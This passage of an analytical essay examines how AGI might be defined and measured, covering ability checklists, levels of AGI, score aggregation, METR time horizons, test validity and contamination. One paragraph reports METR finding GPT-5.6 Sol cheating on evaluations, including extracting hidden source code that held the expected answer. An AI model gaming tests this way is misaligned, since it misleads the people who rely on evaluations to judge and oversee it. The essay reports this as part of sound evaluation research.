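|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 points | Part of memory |
| Hearing and speech | 10 points | Parts of perception and generation |
| Speed | 10 points | Measured separately, across all faculties |
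| Planning | 1 point, within reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Understanding other people | 2 points for theory of mind, plus parts of other abilities | Social cognition, a faculty of its own |
| Metacognition | No separate score | A faculty of its own |
| Attention | No separate score | A faculty of its own |
| Learning | Part of long-term memory storage | A faculty of its own |

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know or think. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. They also count recognising facial expressions under vision and some empathy under common sense. The four points for avoiding hallucinations partly test metacognition, because avoiding them requires detecting gaps in one's own knowledge. Their test therefore includes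 these abilities, but a system could be poor at dealing with people and lose only a few points.

The large weight on the senses is harder to defend. A system that handles only text loses all twenty points for vision and hearing and eight of the ten for working memory, so it can score at most 72% however well it reasons. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for hearing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each additional one probably helps. That seems right, but their framework does not yet specify how much a missing sense should lower a system's score for perception.

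Speed raises a similar problem. The ten speed tasks in Hendrycks and colleagues' test are worth a point each, and both models got the points for reading, writing and arithmetic. Khoja and Hiscott say GPT-5 is much faster than people at all three, but it could not earn extra points to offset its slowness with images and sound. Burnell and colleagues don't treat speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would still measure it throughout, since a self-driving car that identifies a hazard too late is not safe.

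The two groups could also disagree sharply about memory. Burnell and colleagues think that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory may be specific to the human brain, so they would test how well a system keeps track of information by whatever means. They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools. An assistant that saved notes after each conversation and consulted them the next day might do well on memory in DeepMind's framework, while Hendrycks and colleagues could see the notes as covering up an inability to learn. But if a system looked up a historical date online, for example, Burnell and colleagues would say that the test had measured its ability to search, not its memory.

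### Should physical skill count?

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and "actuators", the parts that produce movement. This reasoning is easy to accept when applied to people, since someone who loses the use of their hands is no less intelligent. But the test does not follow it consistently. It gives three points for the system's voice and one for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, and both depend partly on the equipment that produces the output. CHC theory does not require leaving out physical skill either, because some versions of it include tentative broad abilities for movement and touch.

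Burnell and colleagues list motor control, which they define as controlling a body or robotic parts, under generation. They say touch and smell could be useful for cooking or manufacturing, but do not cover them in detail because their importance for intelligence is unclear.

Older ideas of general intelligence often included physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites a 1970 prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. It also describes the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running estimate of progress, still requires that a system can act in the physical world.

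The best reason to include such tasks is that they require thinking as well as dexterity. To make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a machine has to guess which cupboard holds the cups, work out how the coffee maker works and notice if the water is about to overflow. Hendrycks and colleagues test some of the same thinking with questions about images, but a system could answer those correctly and still fail to adjust its own movements in time.

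A test could distinguish an AI system's cognitive ability from the physical limits of a robot by having a person and the system each control the same robot remotely. If the person could make coffee and the system could not, the failure would not be due to the robot's hands. Such a test would be slow and expensive compared with written questions, and it would still leave out skills that require more dexterity than any available robot has.

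The omission of physical skills may be a minor gap if the score is used to compare a system's thinking with a person's, but it is a large one if the score is used to judge which jobs AI could do, because a system could score 100% and be unable to fix a leaking pipe. Hendrycks and colleagues address this with a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

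## How high should the bar be, and must it be cleared everywhere?

A definition of AGI that lists abilities also needs a pass mark and a rule for judging systems that pass on some abilities and fail on others. In 2025, GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Its overall score could be 57% or 0%, depending on how one combines its scores on all ten abilities.

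### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues avoid choosing a single pass mark. They rate a system on two scales, performance and generality, and give each combination a name. "Narrow" systems do one task or a clearly limited set. "General" ones do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Their grid, with some of their examples, looks like this:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
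|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | Online workers doing tasks by hand |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
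| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The last column shows ratings from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues thought the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, such as mathematics and getting facts right. These ratings are now more than three years old. The mathematics rating was clearly out of date by 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in that subject.

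A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. A system that is Superhuman at chess and arithmetic but Emerging at nearly everything else is therefore an Emerging AGI, and a Competent AGI may still be bad at a few things. Morris and colleagues are less clear about how many tasks count as "most". In one place they say that a system can be assumed to have a level, for practical purposes, if it passes the majority of a future benchmark at that level. They then say that the required share will be very high, though probably not 100%, and leave the number to later research. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it is not at a given level.

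These rules can give different results. Suppose a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. It is a Competent AGI if a simple majority is enough, but not if the share has to be 90%. If a few ordinary failures can disqualify a system, even one that passes 97 tasks might not qualify. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. They call the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help a prerequisite for generality, which suggests that strong results on other tasks shouldn't make up for lacking it.

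The grid is most useful for comparing other people's definitions. Morris and colleagues place them as follows:

- **Emerging:** the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that the language models of 2023 were already AGI.
- **Competent:** Legg's definition, by the cognitive tasks people can typically do; Murray Shanahan's, by the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human; and Mustafa Suleyman's test of whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months.
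- **Virtuoso:** the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The placement of OpenAI's definition is debatable. Outperforming humans could mean outperforming nearly every worker, which fits the 99th percentile, or outperforming a typical one, which would put the definition at Competent. But on any reading the definitions are at least one level apart, so people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree by many years about when AGI arrives.

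### The case against a low bar

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig chose the lowest level because earlier AI systems did what their designers had built them to do, whereas language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world. He sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models, though he accepts that the two can separate in people, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still play chess.

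I think this is a reasonable account of what changed. A program that can attempt almost any written task is a different kind of thing from a chess engine, and a word for it is useful. Keeping the standard fixed also has some merit. As Musser notes, the field used to redefine the boundary between people and machines after every advance, and if that practice continued, no system would ever qualify.

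If the bar is low enough that AGI arrived in 2023, the term doesn't help most people who use it, because they want to know about something that hasn't happened yet. They ask when AGI will arrive so they can prepare for job losses or for machines that outwit their operators. They would need another word for the event they care about, and the argument about where to put the line would start again with that word. A low bar also includes systems that do most tasks badly, since the Emerging level requires only the performance of someone with no skill.

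Agüera y Arcas could reply that a definition needn't serve as a warning. If generality and performance are different dimensions, "AGI" can name generality, and forecasters can discuss performance separately. That would be tidy, but people don't use the term that way. Agüera y Arcas himself told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence.

### The case against a high bar

At the other extreme, a definition could require expert performance at everything. No person could meet this standard, which is awkward if the reason for comparing AI with people is that people are the accepted example of general intelligence.

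A bar higher than any one person could clear is still defensible, because a machine doesn't have to be compared with one person. A company can run a million copies of a model and sell it to both surgeons and tax lawyers, so it may make sense to compare the model with a whole workforce. Hardly anyone would dispute the result if a system cleared a bar that high.

Timing is a bigger problem. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI may bring rapid social change and Expert AGI is likely to displace workers in more and more industries. They expect the most extreme risks mainly at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. A government that took "AGI" to mean Virtuoso AGI would start preparing after most of the effects on jobs had already happened.

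The delay could be longer than the levels suggest if, as Gubrud expected, AI develops unevenly. A model might be better than any engineer at programming and designing experiments, but unable to follow the plot of a film. It could speed up AI research or put programmers out of work while failing a test that requires expert performance at everything. It might not pass until years later, when somebody fixes its understanding of films. The test would be a good measure of when AI had no weaknesses left, but a pass could come too late to be a useful sign of when to worry.

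Two researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed standards between these extremes. Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to do what most people typically can, so it needs no expertise. He gives it an even chance of arriving by 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has said in interviews that he wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. His standard is stricter because "all" includes the inventiveness of the best scientists, and because a single missing ability rules a system out.

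Legg's standard is harder to meet than the word "minimal" suggests, because it covers a wide range of tasks even though the bar on each is low. Most people can remember what a colleague said last week, so a model that couldn't would fail, however good it was at mathematics.

### Combining ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points for ten equally weighted abilities, which is equivalent to averaging them. With each ability rescaled to a maximum of 100%, GPT-5 scored 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, for an average of 57%. Averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so GPT-5's perfect scores in mathematics and in reading and writing offset its zero for memory storage.

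In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to averaging scores across abilities. He argues that human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory. A severe weakness in one ability therefore limits the rest, much as the weakest component can limit an engineered system. If he is right, the average overstates the general intelligence of a system with uneven abilities.

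The harshest alternative is to take the lowest score, which for GPT-5 is 0. Oddly, only an improvement in the weakest ability can then raise the overall score. A compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. For two scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5 and the geometric mean is 50, so uneven scores are penalized. GPT-5 still gets 0 under this rule, because a single zero makes the product zero.

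Fourati's solution is to use a whole family of averages. For a number *p*, one raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and then reverses the power:

M(*p*) = [(s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + s₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is lower still (40 for the pair above). As *p* goes further below zero, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(*p*) over values of *p* from −1 to 1. A system with the same score on everything gets that score at every *p*, so its coherence score equals its average.

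By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati calculates the GPT-5 figure from a version of its scores that averages 58%. The scores above give about 23% by the same measure. The formula is undefined at zero when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶.

That floor matters a great deal. The first column of figures below uses GPT-5's published scores, with Fourati's floor for the coherence score only. The other columns show what happens if its score for memory storage is 1%, 5% or 30% and everything else stays the same:

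| Rule | As published | Storage at 1% | Storage at 5% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 57% | 57.5% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 39% | 45% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% | 27% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Coherence score | about 23% | about 36% | about 44% | about 54% |

Nobody would notice whether an assistant stored none of what it hears or 1%, but the difference raises the coherence score by about 13 points and the geometric mean by 39. Graders can't measure that precisely either. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the smallest step is usually one point out of ten for an ability, and a lenient grader who gave GPT-5 one point for storage would raise its geometric mean from 0 to 49%. So a coherence score of 24% mostly shows that at least one of the ten scores is zero, which readers can see from the scores themselves.

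Fourati offers some outside evidence for his measure. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test in the series described earlier. Those results are closer to the model's 24% on his measure than to its average. GPT-4 scores 7% on his measure and 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. I don't find this persuasive, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. A test with easier puzzles would have matched the average instead.

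His argument about dependence is better, but it is about people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with no long-term storage, which suggests that in machines one ability can be missing without weakening the others. But a model with no lasting memory can be excellent at translating short documents and hopeless at managing a project, and no single rule for combining the scores could be right for both jobs.

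The choice of rule also matters less at the top of the scale than in the middle. Each ability in Hendrycks and colleagues' test has a maximum score, so superhuman arithmetic earns no extra credit, and an average of 100% requires 100% on every ability. Their definition of AGI is therefore as strict as one based on the lowest score. The rules give different results only when someone uses the average to measure progress or sets a lower pass mark. For example, a system could average 95% with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on the tenth.

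### How many people would pass?

Requiring a system to do well at everything sounds modest when the level set for each ability is modest. An example is the rule that a system must be above the human median on all ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues discuss this profile but don't make it a condition for AGI. One way to judge the rule is to apply it to people.

Half of all people are above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were unrelated, the share above the median on all of them would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. But people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the share is exactly 1 in 11.

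The proof uses eleven independent numbers drawn from the same normal distribution. A person's score on each of the ten abilities is one of the first ten numbers minus the eleventh. Any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, because they share the eleventh number, which accounts for half the variance of each. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median on an ability when its number is larger than the eleventh. A person is therefore above the median on all ten only when the eleventh number is the smallest. Each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11. Jointly normal scores are fully described by their medians, spreads and correlations, so the chance is the same for any ten abilities with jointly normal scores and these correlations.

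The same construction gives the results for gentler rules. The eleventh number is equally likely to be in any position from smallest to largest, so a person is equally likely to be above the median on none of the abilities, on one, on two and so on up to ten. These are the shares of people who would pass various rules:

| Rule | Unrelated abilities | Correlations of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median on all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
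| Above the median on at least nine | 1 in 93 | 2 in 11 |
| Above the median on at least six | 38% | 45% |
| Above the 90th percentile on all ten | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 |
| Above the 5th percentile on all ten | 60% | about 75% |

Real abilities aren't all correlated to the same degree, so these figures aren't estimates for an actual population. But they show how much harder a bar is to clear when it applies to every ability. With ten abilities and correlations of 0.5, ten people in eleven are below the median on at least one, and nearly all of them manage in everyday life. The share who pass also shrinks as the list grows. With twenty abilities, only 1 person in 21 would be above the median on all of them. A research group that splits one ability into two therefore makes its test harder to pass, even if the questions stay the same.

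I think the rule in the last row deserves more attention. It requires only that a system score above the bottom twentieth of people on every ability. Most people would pass, but a model with no long-term memory would fail. One could combine this rule with a higher requirement on most abilities, such as reaching the median on at least six. That would be close to what people seem to mean when they say that AGI should be about as good as a person at most things and not hopeless at anything.

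### How often does it have to succeed?

A system that can do a task may still fail at it half the time. Some definitions mention reliability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Morris and colleagues, wants "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". One reason Morris and colleagues rejected the 2023 claim that AGI had arrived was that the models weren't reliably correct. But neither gives a required success rate, and the choice of rate can change the results as much as any of the choices above.

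METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best data on this. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model itself usually takes much less than two hours.

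METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that follows these results. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of more than five. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this is only a rough indication of how steep the drop is. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

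A model with a 50% success rate might succeed half the time on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. METR found that GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a task has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. But trying again won't help on the tasks GPT-5 always fails, which are a gap in its generality.

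This only helps if someone can tell which attempt worked. A programmer can test whether code works, but a patient can't easily check which of five diagnoses is right. A reader of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued that users need a higher success rate when results are hard to verify or failure is costly. Long jobs also need a higher success rate at each step. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only 11% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

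Later models have much longer horizons, and METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress is still fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons were the same as for GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be a little over two hours, but the ratio may have grown. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, gives 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, a factor of about ten. It attributes these figures to GPT-6 without citing a source, but they may belong to Claude Opus 4.6, since the first matches Cotra's figure for that model.

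All these numbers are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model hadn't changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which covers 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. GPT-5's 80% horizon is between those two lengths, so a small change in its success rate could move that figure a lot.

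Setting the bar also requires deciding what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An employer would surely count them as failures, and probably as worse than honest ones.

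METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and scores that a computer can calculate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in the November update that required more judgement. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the second, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

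The gap between METR-style estimates and horizons for real work may be large. OpenAI and Google have published horizons for the work their own staff do with AI, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with estimates on METR's scale. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. I wouldn't rely on the exact ratios, because Naam extrapolated the estimates from another index of AI ability rather than using METR's measurements. But a gap in that direction is unsurprising, since METR had already found that models do worse on messier tasks.

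People don't succeed every time either, but for most tasks METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failed attempts into account makes the models' time horizons 28% to 47% longer. The obvious success rate for a definition of AGI to require is the one that skilled people achieve on the same task with the same time and tools. That rate would be very high for adding up a bill and much lower for finding an obscure software bug in an afternoon. A flat requirement of 99% would exclude most of the professionals METR hired.

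## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in machines?

A test score is useful mainly for predicting performance on tasks outside the test. An employer who sets a one-hour exam wants to know how a candidate will do over the next few years. Psychologists have checked this kind of prediction on a great many people, and it works fairly well. An AI system with the same score as a person may perform very differently from that person on the tasks the exam left out.

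### Why a short test is enough for a person

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between a wide range of such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. At a correlation of 0.5, if scores are normally distributed, someone above the median on one test has a two-in-three chance of being above the median on the other.

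Several tests together are more informative, up to a point. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* tests has this correlation with an ability that nobody tested:

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If every pair of tests correlates at *r* = 0.5, a person's average score correlates with their score on a further test at 0.50 when the average covers one test, 0.63 for four and 0.67 for ten, and it can never exceed 0.71. A psychologist therefore gains little by giving someone more than a few tests.

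These figures describe a population of people. Almost anyone who can explain a difficult contract can also remember the next day that they did so. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test but none for storing long-term memories.

### Same score, different ability

Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after, depends on who takes the test. An English vocabulary test measures verbal ability reasonably well among native speakers, but among recent immigrants it partly measures how long they have spoken English.

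To compare two groups fairly, a test needs measurement invariance. This means that people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Without it, equal scores can come from unequal abilities.

A person and an AI model can solve the same puzzle using different rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of three AI models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler relatives of the ARC puzzles. In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and has to output the middle one. People saw the colours, while the models received a number for each colour. One person's rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and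 take the second smallest, which also gave the right answer.

Suppose the row is red, grey and light blue, which the models receive as 2, 5, 8. Both rules pick grey. If the last two colours swap places, the row becomes 2, 8, 5. The person's rule now picks light blue, but Claude's still picks grey.

Beger and colleagues asked people and models for both an answer and the rule behind it on all 480 puzzles. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, solved about 76% of the puzzles when they were presented as numbers, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people had no number codes to exploit, and about 19% of their rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. A model's stated rule may also differ from how it solved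 the puzzle, though the rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

When the models received images instead, accuracy understated their ability. With programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. It often found the rule but failed to apply it, sometimes because it misjudged the size of the grid.

An unusual method isn't a fault in itself. In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against dismissing a machine's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from people's. A calculator doesn't multiply the way a schoolchild does, but its method works for any pair of numbers it can hold. Claude's rule, however, fails when the colours change, so its success on the original puzzle is weaker evidence of how it will do on the next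 one than a person's success would be.

### Is there a general factor in AI?

A few tests could still be informative about AI models if the models' abilities were correlated the way people's are. Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 12 text-based tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

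Some of that difference may come from the tests. Half of them had more than 500 questions, which reduces random error, and none covered spatial ability. The average correlation for the shorter tests alone was 0.63, still higher than in people.

The rest of the structure was less like that found in people. Ilić and Gignac had sorted the tests by four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but these did not emerge as separate factors. The reading and knowledge tests formed one group, and the reasoning and mathematics tests formed no group beyond the general factor. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning knowledge and skill the models picked up in training.

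Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor changes as AI develops. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores were missing. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with results on all five of a core set, which covers general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. He treats this sum as the general factor:

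| Models | Number | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| All, unadjusted | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The first figure is inflated because later models are better at nearly everything, which makes scores on any two benchmarks rise together. The last two rows largely avoid this problem because each covers a year or less. On four of the benchmarks, the figure for models released after that was only 64%, but it comes from four models.

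Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all made their models larger and trained them on more data, so the models improved on everything at once. The companies then began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, programming and tool use. He concludes that AI is developing into a collection of diverse abilities instead of converging on a single general one.

That may be right, but the evidence that correlations have fallen is weak. A correlation of 0.7 measured on seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95, and Krakauer's own statistical checks did not confirm a second factor. Correlations can also shrink when models score close to full marks, because small accidental differences then matter more. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks saturated in this way.

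Krakauer also reports that once he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but removing the factor would produce such a figure even without a trade-off. The general factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so what remains of each model's five standardised scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

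Larger samples support a strong general factor, at least on the usual benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. However, *One Capability or Many?* cites a study that found eight factors in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The number of factors depends partly on how varied the tests are and on the rule for deciding which factors to count.

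### What the factor means for a "human-level" score

Even a perfect general factor would not show that a model with human-level mathematics was human-level at anything else. These analyses compare models with each other and ignore how high the scores are on each test. Imagine five models with these human percentiles:

| Model | Mathematics | Remembering last week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80th | 1st |
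| B | 85th | 2nd |
| C | 90th | 3rd |
| D | 95th | 4th |
| E | 99th | 5th |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so one number is enough to rank them. But estimating a model's memory from its mathematics percentile would give an error of at least 79 points. If no model had any memory, memory scores would not vary, so memory would not contribute to the factor.

A strong factor therefore supports ranking AI models on a single scale. If the factor is weak, that ranking would mislead, because the order would depend on which tests were included. If the factor is changing, as Krakauer believes, a relationship found in older models, such as one between general knowledge and programming, may not hold for new ones. In all three cases, a single score can't establish that a system has reached human level on every ability. Testers have to compare the system with people on each ability separately.

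### When the model has seen the questions

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of a certain kind but has memorised the answers to half of a 100-question benchmark. It will get those 50 right and 60% of the other 50, for a score of 80.

A model that has trained on a test's answers has the same advantage as a person who saw them beforehand. Exam boards keep their papers secret to prevent this, but many AI benchmarks are on the public internet, where developers collect training data. Deleting exact copies from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can sometimes piece together an answer from similar questions that remain.

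The usual remedies address different problems. Private questions, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, prevent a model from memorising the answers in advance, but it may still have practised that type of question far more than any person has. The questions also become less private with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. Rephrasing, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, exposes a model that depends on the exact wording, but a model that has memorised the solution in a more flexible form will still pass.

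Burnell and colleagues also want several formats for each ability, such as multiple choice and open answers, because people and AI systems can both do unusually well or badly on a particular format. In an extreme case, o3 without tools solved 77% of the ConceptARC puzzles when they were presented as numbers and 6% when they were presented as images.

Another option is to change the problem slightly. *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), in The Yale Review, gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis whatever their size, but a solver who subtracts the small ones gets 185. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details. Newer models may solve the kiwi problem easily, but that would prove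 little now that so many people have written about it.

### Controls from the study of infants and animals

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a co-author of the ConceptARC study, thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study babies and animals. Those researchers can't assume that their subjects think like human adults. In her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, she advises testers to beware of seeing human qualities in machines and to design experiments that could prove their own explanation wrong. She also advises them to vary the questions, study how the system reaches its answers, analyse its mistakes, and check whether a system that fails a test lacks the ability or merely can't show it.

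One of her examples is a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a puppet show. A circle with googly eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Given a choice between the triangle and the square, almost all the infants reached for the triangle. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top, and never bounced in the other scene. Perhaps the infants just liked bouncing. The group therefore ran three versions of the show:

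| When the circle bounced | If infants like helpers | If infants like bouncing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After being helped | Choose helper | Choose helper | Helper |
| In the scene with the hinderer | Choose helper | Choose hinderer | Hinderer |
| In both scenes | Choose helper | No preference | No preference |

The first version, which copies the original experiment, can't distinguish between the two explanations. The other two can, and both results favoured the bouncing explanation. In 2015 the original study's lead author replied that changes to the show might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

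Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the same approach to letter puzzles. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? The usual answer is pqrt. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on several types of analogy, but the alphabet appeared many times in its training data. Lewis and Mitchell therefore gave people and GPT models puzzles with altered alphabets. In an alphabet where w comes straight after s, the answer is pqrw. People did about as well as they had with the normal alphabet, while the models did substantially worse.

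That result needs a control too. A model might understand the analogy but lose track of the letter order in an unfamiliar alphabet, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that such side difficulties can hide a real ability. A tester can check by asking which letter comes after s in that alphabet. If the model correctly answers w but still completes the analogy with pqrt, the error did not come from looking up the next letter.

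### Testing the model or the whole system

When o3 could write and run programs, its score on the image puzzles rose from 6% to 29%, partly because it used image-analysis software to read the grids. Which score counts as o3's depends on whether that software is considered part of the system.

Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system because companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may be hard to separate, and the model alone isn't what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Krakauer is less troubled by this, and compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down.

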